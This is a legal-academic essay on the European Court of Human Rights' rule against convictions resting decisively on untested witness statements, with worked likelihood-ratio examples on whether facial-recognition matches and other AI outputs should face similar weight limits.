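The Grand Chamber based the rule on the harm that a mistake in important evidence can do, and on the accused's right to a real chance to answer. Lord Phillips had considered only the risk of unsafe convictions, because he could find no other convincing reason for the rule. A commentary on the UKSC Blog pointed out at the time that the judges had avoided asking whether questioning one's accuser face to face has value in itself.

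The cyclist example is also less clear than it looks. The make, the colour and the beard are good evidence that the visitor read the number plate correctly, which nobody would dispute. The police traced the owner by the number alone, and a misread number would probably have led them to a car and owner that did not match the description. But these details are weaker evidence that the owner was driving, and no evidence of whether the cyclist swerved. If either point is in dispute, the details do not show that the visitor's statement is reliable on it, and the owner has lost the chance to question the only person who saw what happened.

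The objection is still a good one against a flat ban. Cross-examination could hardly have changed how anyone interpreted the telephone call, and ignoring the call altogether protects very few innocent people. Since 2011, though, the European rule has allowed a conviction in such a case to stand if the safeguards are sufficient. The objection now has more force against limits that make no exception for strong evidence, such as Washington's ban on treating a face match as the sole basis for probable cause.

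The English judges also reviewed the law of other countries and, according to the UKSC Blog, found no such rule in Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Lord Judge, then the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, went through a long series of Strasbourg cases, mostly ones in which the Court had found a violation. He concluded that in almost all of them, English law would have excluded the evidence and the defendant would not have been convicted. This suggests that English law is no laxer in general, but it is little help in assessing the statements that English judges do admit, such as the one that made Tahery's trial unfair.

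### Whether the Court gave up too much

Other critics think the Grand Chamber gave in to the English objections too easily. De Wilde shows how the Court's wording changed. In Lucà, the Court had written that decisive reliance on untested evidence means that the rights of the defence "are restricted" to an unacceptable extent. In 2011 the Grand Chamber repeated the sentence as if it were settled law, but changed "are" to "may be".

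Judges Sajó and Karakaş were blunter in their separate opinion, writing that the Court had "departed from its previous position". There is little doubt that it had. Six judges also described the change as a departure, and approved of it, in *Case of Schatschaschwili v. Germany, Joint Dissenting Opinion* (Hirvelä, Popović and colleagues, 2015).

The main drawback is that the rule makes the Court's decisions harder to predict. According to de Wilde, before 2011 lawyers could usually predict fairly well how the Court would decide an absent-witness case. The Court had never, in an ordinary case, found enough safeguards to make up for a decisive statement that the defence could not test. The one apparent exception, S.N. v. Sweden, was unusual because the defence had passed up an opportunity for questioning, and the defence lawyer had discussed the topics with the officer who questioned the witness.

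De Wilde also found the safeguards in Al-Khawaja's case rather weak. Apart from the supporting evidence, they were only a properly recorded police statement and a direction to the jury. The Court gave reasons for trusting the patient's account but did not discuss the months she had waited before reporting the assault, or that she had been under hypnosis when it happened. In Bocos-Cuesta v. the Netherlands (2005), the victims' statements were still held to be decisive despite evidence of similar offences and testimony from people the victims had told, but in 2011 the same kinds of evidence saved Al-Khawaja's conviction. De Wilde suggests this may be because the defence could cross-examine the supporting witnesses in Al-Khawaja's case.

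The Grand Chamber defended the change by calling an absolute rule a "blunt and indiscriminate instrument". It preferred to weigh the interests of the defence, victims, witnesses and the public in each case. This approach can also help the accused. In Mirilashvili v. Russia (2008), the Court considered all the circumstances together and found the trial unfair, even though the untested statements were not decisive.

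*Schatschaschwili* shows how unpredictable the weighing can be. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found the trial fair by five votes to two, according to the Court's summary, and the Grand Chamber then reversed that result by a single vote. A dissent from the chamber judgment objected that the accused could not even ask the women why they had failed to identify him from photographs.

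Hirvelä and five other judges agreed with the Grand Chamber majority on every general principle, but they considered the technical evidence and the similar robbery in Kassel very strong supporting evidence. They also did not accept that the prosecutors should have foreseen that the defence would never get to question the women. Latvia had treaty obligations to help with a video hearing, and Schatschaschwili himself said he had expected to cross-examine the women at the trial.

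Kjølbro went further, arguing that safeguards exist so that a court can assess reliability properly, and that the German judges had done so in detail. In his view, the majority was treating the failure to appoint a defence lawyer in time as almost automatically making the trial unfair. His argument is consistent if the rule's only purpose is accuracy, but a well-reasoned judgment cannot replace questions that nobody asked if the accused should also have a chance to answer.

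Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how the Court has decided these cases since 2011, so it is hard to say how often the disagreement matters. Hirvelä and colleagues offer only a rough statement on a narrower point, that in a large majority of the later cases the Court had not found a trial unfair simply because the state lacked a good reason for a witness's absence.

They supported that approach because the opposite would have created another indiscriminate rule. De Wilde had already worried about this in 2012. He imagined someone convicted of shouting eleven insults, ten of them proved by other witnesses, and asked whether the state would have to trace the eleventh witness abroad. He thought the effort a court demands should depend on how much the witness matters.

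Kjølbro also denied that "significant weight" was a third category alongside sole and decisive evidence. The Court uses that label for evidence that is clearly important but may or may not be decisive. If a court cannot tell whether such evidence was decisive, he argued, it should treat it as decisive. This rule is useful to anyone checking compliance from a file, because an official then gains nothing by keeping vague records.

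### Dutch courts: support for what the accused disputes

National courts have had to apply the rule every week, and some have made it more concrete. A Dutch statute already barred courts from convicting someone on the statement of a single witness. But the Dutch government explained, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that this ban applies only to the charge as a whole. The limit is therefore fairly easy to satisfy.

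*NTS 2020/32* (2020), a case note in a Dutch law journal, sets out the more demanding formula that the Dutch Supreme Court has used since 2017. A court may use the statement of a witness whom the defence tried and failed to question if the conviction does not rest decisively on it, or if there are enough safeguards to make up for the missed questioning. Whether the conviction rests decisively on the statement depends on how far other evidence supports the parts that the accused disputes. A judge can list the disputed points and look for evidence on each, which is much easier than estimating what share of a decision came from one witness.

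The Dutch question also helps with the detective's file. The man disputes being the person on the camera, not where he lives or what he owns, and his address and jacket do little to support the match on that point.

Judges can still disagree about the answer. The case note describes a conviction for growing cannabis in a rented house in Wassenaar between December 2012 and July 2013. The resident told police that the man who managed the house had asked him to guard the plants and had shown him around the growing rooms. The manager had also introduced him to two other people, who paid him 150 euros a week. The defence had too little opportunity to question the resident about this. The manager admitted visiting about once a week but denied knowing about the plants. He said his many phone calls with the resident were about a gold deal.

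The manager's lawyer argued that the other evidence had no value of its own, because the court had interpreted it in light of the resident's story and it could fit the manager's story equally well. Advocate General Aben, who advised the Supreme Court on the case, largely agreed. He wrote that nothing else directly showed that the manager had helped to grow the cannabis, and that the remaining clues were too weak to stop the resident's statements from being decisive.

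The Supreme Court disagreed and let the conviction stand. It pointed out that the manager had recruited the resident and visited the house weekly, that several rooms contained growing equipment, and that nothing in the file supported the gold deal. A receipt also showed that he had paid an energy bill for the house, which he had denied. The receipt was direct evidence of the payment, but his knowledge of the plants, which mattered far more, still had to be inferred from several facts. That inference was fairly natural, given his weekly visits to a house full of plants.

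The Supreme Court asked only whether the lower court's finding was understandable, so its ruling does not show that another court would have been wrong to find the resident's statements decisive. The defence lawyer van der Meij has written that the value Dutch courts gave supporting evidence was not always convincing. The government had also acknowledged to parliament that judges may assess such evidence differently from case to case.

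The Dutch presumption that the defence has an interest in questioning incriminating witnesses also has a gap. Ligthart, Bemelmans and Bijlsma (2023), in *Het ondervragingsrecht ten aanzien van belastende deskundigen in strafzaken*, report that in September 2022 the Supreme Court declined to apply the presumption in full to experts who give incriminating evidence.

### German and English courts

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a slightly different approach in a July 2000 judgment. An investigating judge had questioned the key witness without a defence lawyer, although the authorities should have appointed one. The court held that trial judges must evaluate such evidence with particular care and may normally rely on it only if important evidence from outside the statement confirms it.

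This combines a corroboration requirement with an instruction to be cautious. It serves accuracy well but does not restore the accused's chance to ask questions. In Schatschaschwili's case, the Göttingen court was satisfied that the evidence as a whole supported the two women's accounts, but the European Court of Human Rights still found the trial unfair.

Under section 125 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, an English trial judge must take a case away from the jury if it depends wholly or partly on hearsay that is so unconvincing, given its importance to the case, that a conviction would be unsafe. The Court of Appeal explained that the judge usually decides this after hearing all the evidence. The judge considers both how reliable the hearsay is and how much depends on it. Section 124 also lets the defence present material that damages the absent witness's credibility.

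Section 125 meets the English judges' own objections. It doesn't require jurors to perform mental gymnastics or judges to predict what will be decisive, and it still allows a reliable statement to support a conviction. However, it depends on the judge noticing when hearsay is unconvincing. The judge in Tahery's case had this power, and the case still went to the jury. The UKSC Blog commentary also questioned whether the Supreme Court had placed too much faith in the 2003 Act.

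English judges also limit the weight that juries may place on an accused person's silence. Section 38 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 forbids a conviction based solely on an inference from that silence, and judges routinely tell jurors not to convict wholly or mainly on that basis. This instruction is close to the one that Lord Phillips thought few jurors could follow. Judges evidently consider this instruction worth giving, though that does not prove that jurors obey it.

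The instruction also requires jurors to find that the rest of the prosecution's case is strong enough to call for an answer before they hold silence against the accused. The other evidence does not have to prove guilt by itself, so silence can still affect the verdict. In this respect the English approach is less strict than a literal reading of the Maryland bill, which may require the other evidence to establish probable cause without the match.

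## When one piece of evidence decides a case: a worked analysis

De Wilde found two tests of decisiveness in the European Court's definition. The four cases below use simple arithmetic to show when tests like these disagree. Judges rarely put numbers on evidence, and the numbers here are invented. They are still useful, because a rule that gives odd results when everyone agrees on the numbers is unlikely to do better when nobody agrees on them.

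### Odds and likelihood ratios

The detective wants to know whether the man in the booking photograph is the person on the shop's camera. Odds compare the chance that he is with the chance that he isn't. Suppose the detective starts with odds of 1 to 100, as if the person on camera were equally likely to be any of 101 men.

A likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. If the thief certainly owns a dark jacket, and half of all other men own a similar one, finding such a jacket in the man's wardrobe has an LR of 2. Evidence with an LR of 1 makes no difference, and an LR below 1 counts against the conclusion.

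The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for combining these numbers, which is a version of Bayes' theorem:

final odds = prior odds × LR of the first item × LR of the second item, and so on

In one of its examples, matching hair colour has a likelihood ratio of 40 and a DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 200. Together they turn prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

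Each likelihood ratio has to take account of the evidence already counted. At the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a blonde woman, a ponytail and other features as if they were unrelated, and got a probability of 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because a man with a beard is more likely than other men to have a moustache.

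*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) explains that an LR of 1,000 for a face match should mean that two pictures of the same man would produce the software's score 1,000 times as often as pictures of two different men. It does not mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the pictures show the same man. From the detective's starting point, the match alone gives odds of 10 to 1 that they do, or a probability of 91%.

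The cases below use a decision threshold of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, which some theorists have proposed as a reading of "beyond reasonable doubt". The usual decision-theory argument supports this threshold if a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The threshold for an arrest is much lower.

### Two measures of decisiveness

Under the removal test, an item of evidence is decisive if the decision would have been different without it. Another way to measure decisiveness is to calculate the item's share of the evidence's total strength. LRs multiply, but their logarithms add, which makes logarithms convenient for dividing up the total. In base 10, an LR of 1,000 counts as 3 and an LR of 10 as 1, so the stronger item has a 75% share. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) mentions a book by the statistician I. J. Good as a source of the phrase "weight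 of evidence", which Good measured by the logarithm of the LR.

| Case | LR of the match | LR of the other evidence | Probability with the match | Probability without it | Match's share of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5 | 98% | 5% | 81% |
| B | 2 | 1,500 | 97% | 94% | 9% |
| C | 10,000 | 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99% | 50% |
| D, independent witness | 200 | 20 | 98% | 17% | 64% |
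| D, line-up built around the match | 200 | 1.5 | 75% | 1%, with the line-up also removed | 93% |

Case A is roughly the detective's file. Suppose the man's address has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and his jacket has one of 2, for a combined ratio of 5. The odds are 50 to 1 with the match and 1 to 20 without it. The match is decisive on both measures, but a ban on sole reliance would still allow the decision.

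### A weak item that tips the balance

In case B, the police have a fingerprint from the till with an LR of 1,500, which brings the probability to 94%. A match from a very blurred image, with an LR of only 2, raises it to 97%, which is over the threshold. Under the removal test, the match was decisive, even though it contributes only about 9% of the log-likelihood.

The removal test is right in a narrow sense, since the decision would have been different without the match. But removing the jacket would also have changed the decision. The result also depends on the threshold, because at 90% the fingerprint would have been enough. This illustrates the English judges' old complaint that any useful item of evidence might be the one that finally convinces.

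The log-likelihood share avoids this problem but has others. In *Regina v Adams*, a 1996 English rape case, the defendant's DNA matched, but he did not fit the victim's description and she had not picked him out. Evidence in his favour has an LR below 1, so its logarithm is negative. If the match had an LR of 10,000 and the victim's failure to recognise him an LR of one fifth, the match's share of the total would be 121%. A rule that no item may supply more than half of the total would be awkward to apply to such a case.

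If a weight limit is meant to improve accuracy, it seems more useful to ask how far the probability falls if the match turns out to be worthless. It falls by three points in case B and by 93 in case A. A legislature could therefore require the other evidence to reach a lower threshold on its own, say 50%. Case B would pass easily and case A would fail. The English rule on silence already works roughly like this, since the rest of the prosecution's case must be strong enough to call for an answer. The 50% figure is arbitrary, and someone would have to justify it.

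### Two items that are each enough

In case C, the police have a very clear match and a DNA trace from the counter, each with a likelihood ratio (LR) of 10,000. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, the two items together give odds of a million to one. With only one of them, the odds are still 100 to 1, so neither is decisive under the removal test, even though removing both would return the odds to 1 to 100.

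The same difficulty arises in legal cases about causation. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, removing only one fire would not have saved the house, yet it would be absurd to say that neither caused the damage. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed asking instead whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each fire passes this test, and so does each item in case C.

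Wright's test, however, is too broad for weight limits. In case A, the match alone gives odds of only 10 to 1, while the match and the jacket together give 20 to 1, which is just enough. The jacket is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, even though the address is also in the file and the decision would stand without the jacket. If almost any piece of evidence can count as a cause of the decision, a rule against relying on such causes would exclude almost all evidence.

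The removal test's answer in case C is better for this purpose. A limit on machine outputs is meant to keep people from being harmed by a machine's error, and here the DNA would have justified the decision anyway. The answer becomes dangerous only if both items are of the restricted kind, because each can make the other look unimportant. This can happen with two face matches or with two untested statements, and the latter is close to what happened in *Jaupi*. An auditor therefore has to remove all the restricted items together.

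Two face recognition programs are also less independent than they look. Geradts compared eight systems on computer-generated faces from 18 ancestry groups. For 15 of the groups, the false match rate was either above average in all seven systems with complete results or below average in all seven. A second program that agrees with the first may be repeating the first one's mistake, so the second match has a lower likelihood ratio given the first match than it would have alone.

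### Corroboration that the match produced

In case D, the match has an LR of 200 and the shop assistant picks the man out of a line-up. Suppose she would pick the thief 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 3% of the time. Her identification then has an LR of 20, and the final odds that he is the thief are 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

But the software chose this man because he resembles the thief, so the assistant might pick him 40% of the time even if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio of her identification is now 60 divided by 40, or 1.5, even though she is just as honest and observant as before. The odds fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, which is well below the threshold.

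Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, contrasts face matches with fingerprint matches. After the Madrid bombing, a false fingerprint match led investigators to Brandon Mayfield, but the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. There was no reason to expect the two men to look alike, so a witness who had seen the bomber could have helped to expose the mistake. A false face match produces a suspect who looks like the culprit, so a witness is likely to miss the error.

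Geradts's results suggest how easily software can make that kind of error. When the systems compared computer-generated look-alikes, they gave 7–9% of the pairs an LR above 100, although the pairs represented different people. The choice of the other people in the line-up matters too, because witnesses tend to choose the suspect if nobody else fits their description, according to Colloff, Wade and Strange. Police have used line-ups built around a face match in real investigations.

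The removal test can give the wrong answer here if the auditor removes only the match. Suppose the file in case D also contains phone records that put the man near the shop, with an LR of 100. With the match removed and the identification still valued at 20, the odds are 20 to 1, so the decision seems not to depend on the match. But the man was put in the line-up only because of the match. Removing the identification as well leaves only the phone records and even odds, so the match was decisive.

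Removing a match therefore means removing what it produced. But applying this to everything the police found later is stricter than accuracy requires. Suppose the match led them to search the man's flat, where they found the stolen goods. They would never have looked there without the software, but an innocent look-alike is no more likely than anyone else to have the goods at home. The discovery therefore keeps nearly all its value as evidence even if the match was a mistake. A strict reading of Maryland's phrase "independently obtained" would exclude the goods along with the line-up. A better test for accuracy is how likely the new evidence would be if the match were false. The line-up identification would still be quite likely, but finding the goods would be very unlikely.

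Because of the same dependence, a piece of evidence's log-likelihood share can change with the order in which the court considers the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two security cameras that film the same spot from a similar angle. If someone who merely resembles the defendant walks past one, he probably walks past the other, so the second recording adds almost nothing to the first. The recording the court considers first gets nearly all of their combined share, although the two are equally good.

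### What a numerical cap costs

A legislature could avoid these measurements by capping how much a match may count. In case A, capping the match's LR at 10 reduces the final odds to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%.

If the LR of 1,000 was correct, then in 50 of every 51 cases like this one, the man is the person on the camera. The cap protects the one innocent man by letting the 50 guilty men go, which is more than a 19-to-1 preference for avoiding wrongful convictions can justify. If the true LR was only 10, 17 of the 51 men are guilty, and acting on the match would have wronged the other 34. Whether the cap is sensible therefore depends on how far anyone can trust the LR of 1,000.

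A known error rate belongs in the LR from the start. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) show how to include it in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. They assume that a laboratory always reports a match when the samples come from the same person. The LR of a reported match is then roughly one divided by the sum of two probabilities: that another person happens to share the profile, and that the laboratory reports a match by mistake. If the profile occurs in one person in a billion but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons of different profiles, the LR is about 1,000. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the final odds are then only 10 to 1, and they fall to even if the laboratory errs once in 100 comparisons.

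The laboratory's error rate therefore already limits how high the LR can go, and adding a legal cap of 10 would penalise the same error twice. A cap can also fail to correct a known error if the error is large. If tests show that a match reported with an LR of 1,000 should have an LR of 2, capping it at 10 still overstates it fivefold.

Caps make more sense against errors that nobody has measured. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape on the victim's identification, similar hair and a DNA match, despite eleven alibi witnesses. The laboratory had misread a mixture of two people's DNA as one person's. Thompson and his co-authors point out that juries rarely heard how likely this sort of mistake was, though courts often insisted on precise figures for the chance of a coincidental match.

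People often have some idea of how uncertain an LR is, even when they don't know the exact error rate. Suppose the software in case A always finds a true match and probably has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, but there is a 10% chance that the rate on images like this one is 1 in 10. We should average the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, which gives about 1 in 92. The match's LR is then about 92 rather than 1,000, and the final probability is 82%. Even a 2% chance of the worse rate lowers the final probability to 94%, just under the threshold.

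Like a cap, this calculation limits the weight of the evidence, but it does so in proportion to the doubt about the software. A fixed cap of 10 treats a 10% chance that the software is bad as a certainty. However, the averaging requires someone to estimate that chance, and a vendor and a defence lawyer are unlikely to agree on it.

Forensic statisticians disagree about how to report this kind of doubt. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, argue that a likelihood ratio should not have a probability distribution of its own. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, suggest a compromise of moving the reported value towards 1 when test data are limited. For example, an expert whose estimate ranges from 100 to 10,000 might report "at least 100".

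One tested method puts a numerical cap on the likelihood ratio (LR) a system may report. It adds one hypothetical misleading result to the test data and calculates the LR at which that result would make the system perform worse than one that always reports an LR of 1. That value is the cap, and it generally rises as the laboratory collects more test data. Geradts applied the method to face recognition, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's `lir.algorithms.bayeserror` module does the calculation. A legislature that wanted a cap would do better to adopt this method than to write a number into a statute, because the cap would then depend on how high an LR the test data support.

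Even good test data may not cover the case at hand. Geradts found that when one conversion from scores to LRs was used for everyone, the LRs on simulated CCTV and video were too high for South and Southeast Asian faces and too low for European ones, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes. Photographs of real people showed errors in the same direction, but the difference ranged from about sixfold to fifteenfold in one collection and was only around twofold in another with better images. An expert who knows this can say which way the LR is probably wrong for a particular suspect, but not by how much. A cap based on the system's average performance would not correct this error.

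### Why courts resist the numbers

In *Adams*, the English Court of Appeal said that Bayes' theorem plunges a jury into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". In *R v T* (2010), a murder case involving marks from Nike trainers, the court ruled out likelihood ratios except for DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base, according to Slaw's *Probability, Nike Trainers, and Murder*. More than 60 people joined a group to defend probabilistic reasoning in criminal courts.

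The court's concern about the statistical base was reasonable. A laboratory can measure a face recognition system's accuracy on thousands of pairs of images, but nobody has a comparable figure for this shop assistant's accuracy that afternoon. Aitken and Taroni, who support statistical reasoning, concede in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* that lawyers, judges, jurors and even forensic scientists do not always handle probability competently.

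Some objections would remain even if everyone were good at arithmetic. The calculation needs prior odds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that starting a trial with some probability of guilt is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. The result also depends heavily on the prior odds chosen. If the detective had found the man by searching a large database, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 100, case A would end at 83% and nobody should convict.

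A high probability may also not be enough. In a well-known hypothetical, 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and the prosecutor charges one of the 25 at random. The probability that he took part is 96%, above the threshold, but most people agree that a court must acquit him. One explanation uses a different idea of weight, which the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1921. In his sense, an argument gains weight as the amount of relevant evidence grows, whether or not that evidence makes the conclusion more probable. If the detective checks the matched man's alibi and the result is inconclusive, the probability of guilt hardly changes, but the decision rests on more evidence. Requiring corroboration makes someone look for that further evidence, which is a reason to require it regardless of how accurate the match is.

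These are good reasons to keep the formula out of a jury room, but weaker reasons for a legislature to ignore it when drafting a limit, since the tainted and untainted line-ups differ whether or not anyone puts numbers on them. Psychologists have found a more awkward problem for the removal test. People tend to fit evidence into a story, and they often revise their view of individual items as they lean towards a verdict. A detective who has seen the match may come to think that the jacket is unusual, and taking the match out of the file will not reverse that judgment.

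## Whether an AI output is untested evidence

The European rule applies to evidence whose source the accused had no adequate chance to question. Facial recognition software cannot be cross-examined, but an expert can run the shop's photograph through the same software a hundred times with small changes and compare the results. Nobody could do that with the frightened bystander in Tahery's case. Whether a match is untested therefore depends largely on whether the defence gets the chance to run such tests.

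### The case for extending the rule

Article 6(3)(d) covers more than people who speak in court. In Georgios Papageorgiou v. Greece (2003), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a fraud conviction based on copies of cheques and extracts from a bank's computer files. The Greek courts had never examined the originals, and the Court found the trial unfair.

Both reasons for the rule seem to apply to software. One was that a convincing statement can be wrong. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, based on evidence from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software.

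The other reason was that the accused must have a real chance to answer the evidence. Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law in Basel, gives the example of a car that warns its driver he is drowsy. If he then crashes, a prosecutor may want to use the warning against him. Gless points out in *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* that courts have rules for proving that a driver was speeding or drunk, but none for explaining how a car produced a drowsiness warning, and a driver who insists he was wide awake has nobody to question about it.

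Gless separates three kinds of machine data. Raw data are unprocessed recordings, such as a temperature. Measurement data are calculated from raw data by a method that others can follow if they know the algorithm, such as a car's speed calculated from its wheel sensors. Evaluative data, such as the drowsiness warning, come from processing too complex to reconstruct fully, often because it involves machine learning. The comparison with an absent witness is strongest for evaluative data, which include face matches.

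### Why software is not an absent witness

A lawyer cross-examines an eyewitness to expose lies, a bad view or a poor memory. Software has no motive to lie, so a court need only worry about mistakes. This difference is real but small, because mistakes alone can lead to wrongful convictions, as they did with the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. A vendor may want to sell the software and a detective may want a suspect, but a court can call both as ordinary witnesses.

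A more serious objection is that a laboratory can test software on thousands of cases with known answers, which no one can do with an eyewitness to a stabbing. After good testing, a court may know far more about a program's reliability than it will ever know about an eyewitness's.

An error rate describes a class of images, so it cannot show whether the software confused the accused man with somebody else in this one. Cross-examination can probe that kind of specific mistake in a witness's testimony. An expert can investigate it in the software by cropping the picture differently, changing the brightness, or removing the man from the database to see who comes up next. The software cannot explain its results, but an expert can query it many more times than a lawyer could question a witness.

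An AI output is usually easier to test than a witness's statement, so it is harder for the state to excuse a failure to test it. The usual reasons for keeping software from the defence are the vendor's trade secrets, the cost, and police reluctance to reveal their methods. These seem weak compared with a witness's death, particularly if the authorities could have prevented the problem, as in *Schatschaschwili*. The closest equivalent to a witness's death is losing the relevant version of the software when the vendor replaces it, and the police could often prevent that by requiring the vendor to keep a copy.

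### What scholars and professional bodies propose

Gless argues that the defence could use Article 6(3)(d) to seek "knowledge parity" with the prosecution. She thinks the defence needs the raw data and the system's source code, specifications, intended purpose and training data to challenge an output properly. If a court can neither give the defence enough access nor validate the output otherwise, it must exclude the output when deciding on guilt. Her remedy is a rule of admissibility, not a limit on weight. She also reports that courts in the countries her book studies tend to admit AI evidence without much scrutiny.

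In *Unpacking AI Evidence*, Ligeti (2024) defines AI evidence as output that an AI system generates autonomously, by machine learning, and that somebody uses to establish guilt or innocence. This covers a face match used at trial but not one that only gave the police a name. Gless warns that the distinction between a lead and evidence is becoming less clear.

The fullest set of proposals comes from the International Association of Penal Law (AIDP, from its French initials). Its members adopted 32 resolutions in Buenos Aires in March 2023, which appear in full in Lelieur (2023), *Artificial Intelligence and Administration of Criminal Justice*. None of them prohibits a conviction based solely or decisively on AI evidence. According to AIDP's *International Colloquia*, such resolutions are final and its congress only approves them. The text that AIDP (2024) published for its Paris congress contains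 no such rule either.

Resolutions 16 and 23 set similar limits, but neither concerns proof of guilt. Resolution 16 covers tools that estimate how likely someone is to offend. It forbids their use in sentencing and for severe measures such as detention. A decision on milder measures may not rest solely on the probabilities these tools produce. Under Resolution 23, an appeal decision may not rest solely on software that analyses earlier judgments.

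For evidence, the association prefers disclosure and exclusion. It wants anyone who presents an AI probability in court to state the system's error rate and explain how the system works. It also wants the accused to have access to the source code and training data, even if the vendor claims trade secrets, and financial help to hire an expert. Resolution 28 forbids courts to use probabilities from systems that nobody can fully explain. The preamble notes that facial recognition relies on deep learning, which becomes harder to explain as it grows more complex, so a literal reading would probably exclude the detective's match altogether. A conviction could still rest solely on evidence from an explainable system.

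A Council of Europe working group has also focused on access. Under its draft, as Gless describes it, states would have to provide ways to test whether data from AI systems are trustworthy, and both prosecutors and defendants could obtain data across borders.

Excluding AI evidence can also hurt the person the rule is meant to protect. In 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Court of Cassation*, Italy's highest criminal court refused to let new AI evidence reopen a final conviction that rested mainly on wiretaps, because the scientific value of the voice-recognition software had not yet been shown. The European rule restricts only evidence against the accused, so a weight limit modelled on it would not have applied in this case.

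### Detention on secret evidence

In A and Others v. the United Kingdom (2009), the European Court of Human Rights applied the idea of decisive evidence to a case that was not a criminal trial. After the attacks of September 2001, British law allowed the government to detain foreigners without charge if it suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. The detainees could appeal to a special commission, which heard some of the evidence in secret. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represented each man in the closed sessions but normally could not speak to him after seeing the secret material.

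The complaint fell under Article 5(4), which entitles a detained person to have a court review the detention. Because the men had been detained for so long, the Grand Chamber held that they needed much the same protection as defendants in a criminal trial. It accepted that the government could keep sources and details secret if the open allegations were specific enough to answer. A man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates could offer an alibi without knowing who had informed on him. But the procedure was unfair if the open material contained only general assertions and the commission relied "solely or to a decisive degree" on the secret material.

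The Court found a violation for four men and none for five others. In two of the four cases, the open evidence was about raising or moving money, while the evidence connecting the money with terrorism stayed secret. Those two men could explain their bank accounts but could not answer the accusation that the money was connected with terrorism. The Dutch courts would have found the same gap by asking whether there was support for the points the accused disputed.

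Four months later the House of Lords applied the ruling to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. The government must disclose at least the gist of its case, however strong the secret evidence is, a duty English lawyers call "gisting". Lord Phillips, who declined to follow Strasbourg in *Horncastle* the same year, wrote the leading judgment. He explained that the public needs to see justice done rather than take it on trust, which applies regardless of how accurate the evidence is.

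A face match would often pass the gist test, because a claim like "You were in this shop at 4 p.m. on Tuesday" is specific enough for a person to answer without understanding the software. A fraud score is much less likely to pass. "The system rates you high risk" contains no specific allegation, so a person can answer it only if they learn what produced the score.

### The ByLock messages

Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (2023) is the closest the Court has come to ruling on machine outputs. Yalçınkaya was a teacher in Kayseri. A Turkish court sentenced him to more than six years in prison for belonging to the movement that the government blames for the attempted coup of July 2016. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the authorities said only members used. The court also cited his bank account and his membership of a trade union and an association.

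Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained the data from ByLock's server in Lithuania and processed them before handing them to prosecutors. Yalçınkaya asked to see the raw data and to have independent experts examine them. He had some reason to worry about mistakes, because prosecutors in Ankara announced in December 2017 that other apps had sent more than 11,000 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge.

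The Grand Chamber found the trial unfair by 16 votes to 1. It noted that electronic evidence is easier to alter or damage than most evidence, and that judges may find it hard to check, but it declined to set stricter or looser standards of fairness for such evidence in general. The Turkish courts had given no reasons for withholding the raw data, though a state may sometimes have good ones. They had also not responded to the applicant's request for an independent examination, or to his doubts about how the agency had handled the data. Without such safeguards, he had no genuine opportunity to challenge the evidence.

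The Court said it had no grounds to doubt the data's accuracy, at least as evidence that he had used the app. He therefore won without showing that the software had made a mistake, which fits the second reason for the European rule much better than the first.

The Court also found, by 11 votes to 6, a breach of Article 7, which forbids punishment without law. Turkish judges had treated use of ByLock as almost automatic proof of membership, including the necessary intent. In Damaška's terms, this practice had a positive effect, since one technical finding nearly compelled a conviction. Better access to the data would not have fixed this, because the judges' error was in what they inferred from the data.

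About 8,500 similar complaints were pending in Strasbourg at the time. In Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye (2025), the Court applied the ruling to another 239 applicants.

The ByLock data in *Yalçınkaya* were mostly connection records, closer to Gless's raw data than to a face match, so the case is not quite a ruling on AI. The Court relied on the general right to a fair trial in Article 6(1), not on the right to question witnesses. Article 6(1) may be the better basis for challenging machine outputs, because a defendant can use it without arguing that software is a witness.

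### Safeguards for machine outputs

Most of the Court's counterbalancing factors have a counterpart for software, though the two rarely do exactly the same job.

| Safeguard for an untested witness | Counterpart for a machine output | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reasoning by the court | A stated error rate for similar inputs, and reasons for accepting this result | The rate describes many cases, not this one |
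| Video of earlier questioning | The saved image, settings and scores | Viewers can judge a person's hesitation, but a score means little without an expert |
| Corroboration | Evidence that the output did not help to produce | A second program may repeat the first one's mistake |
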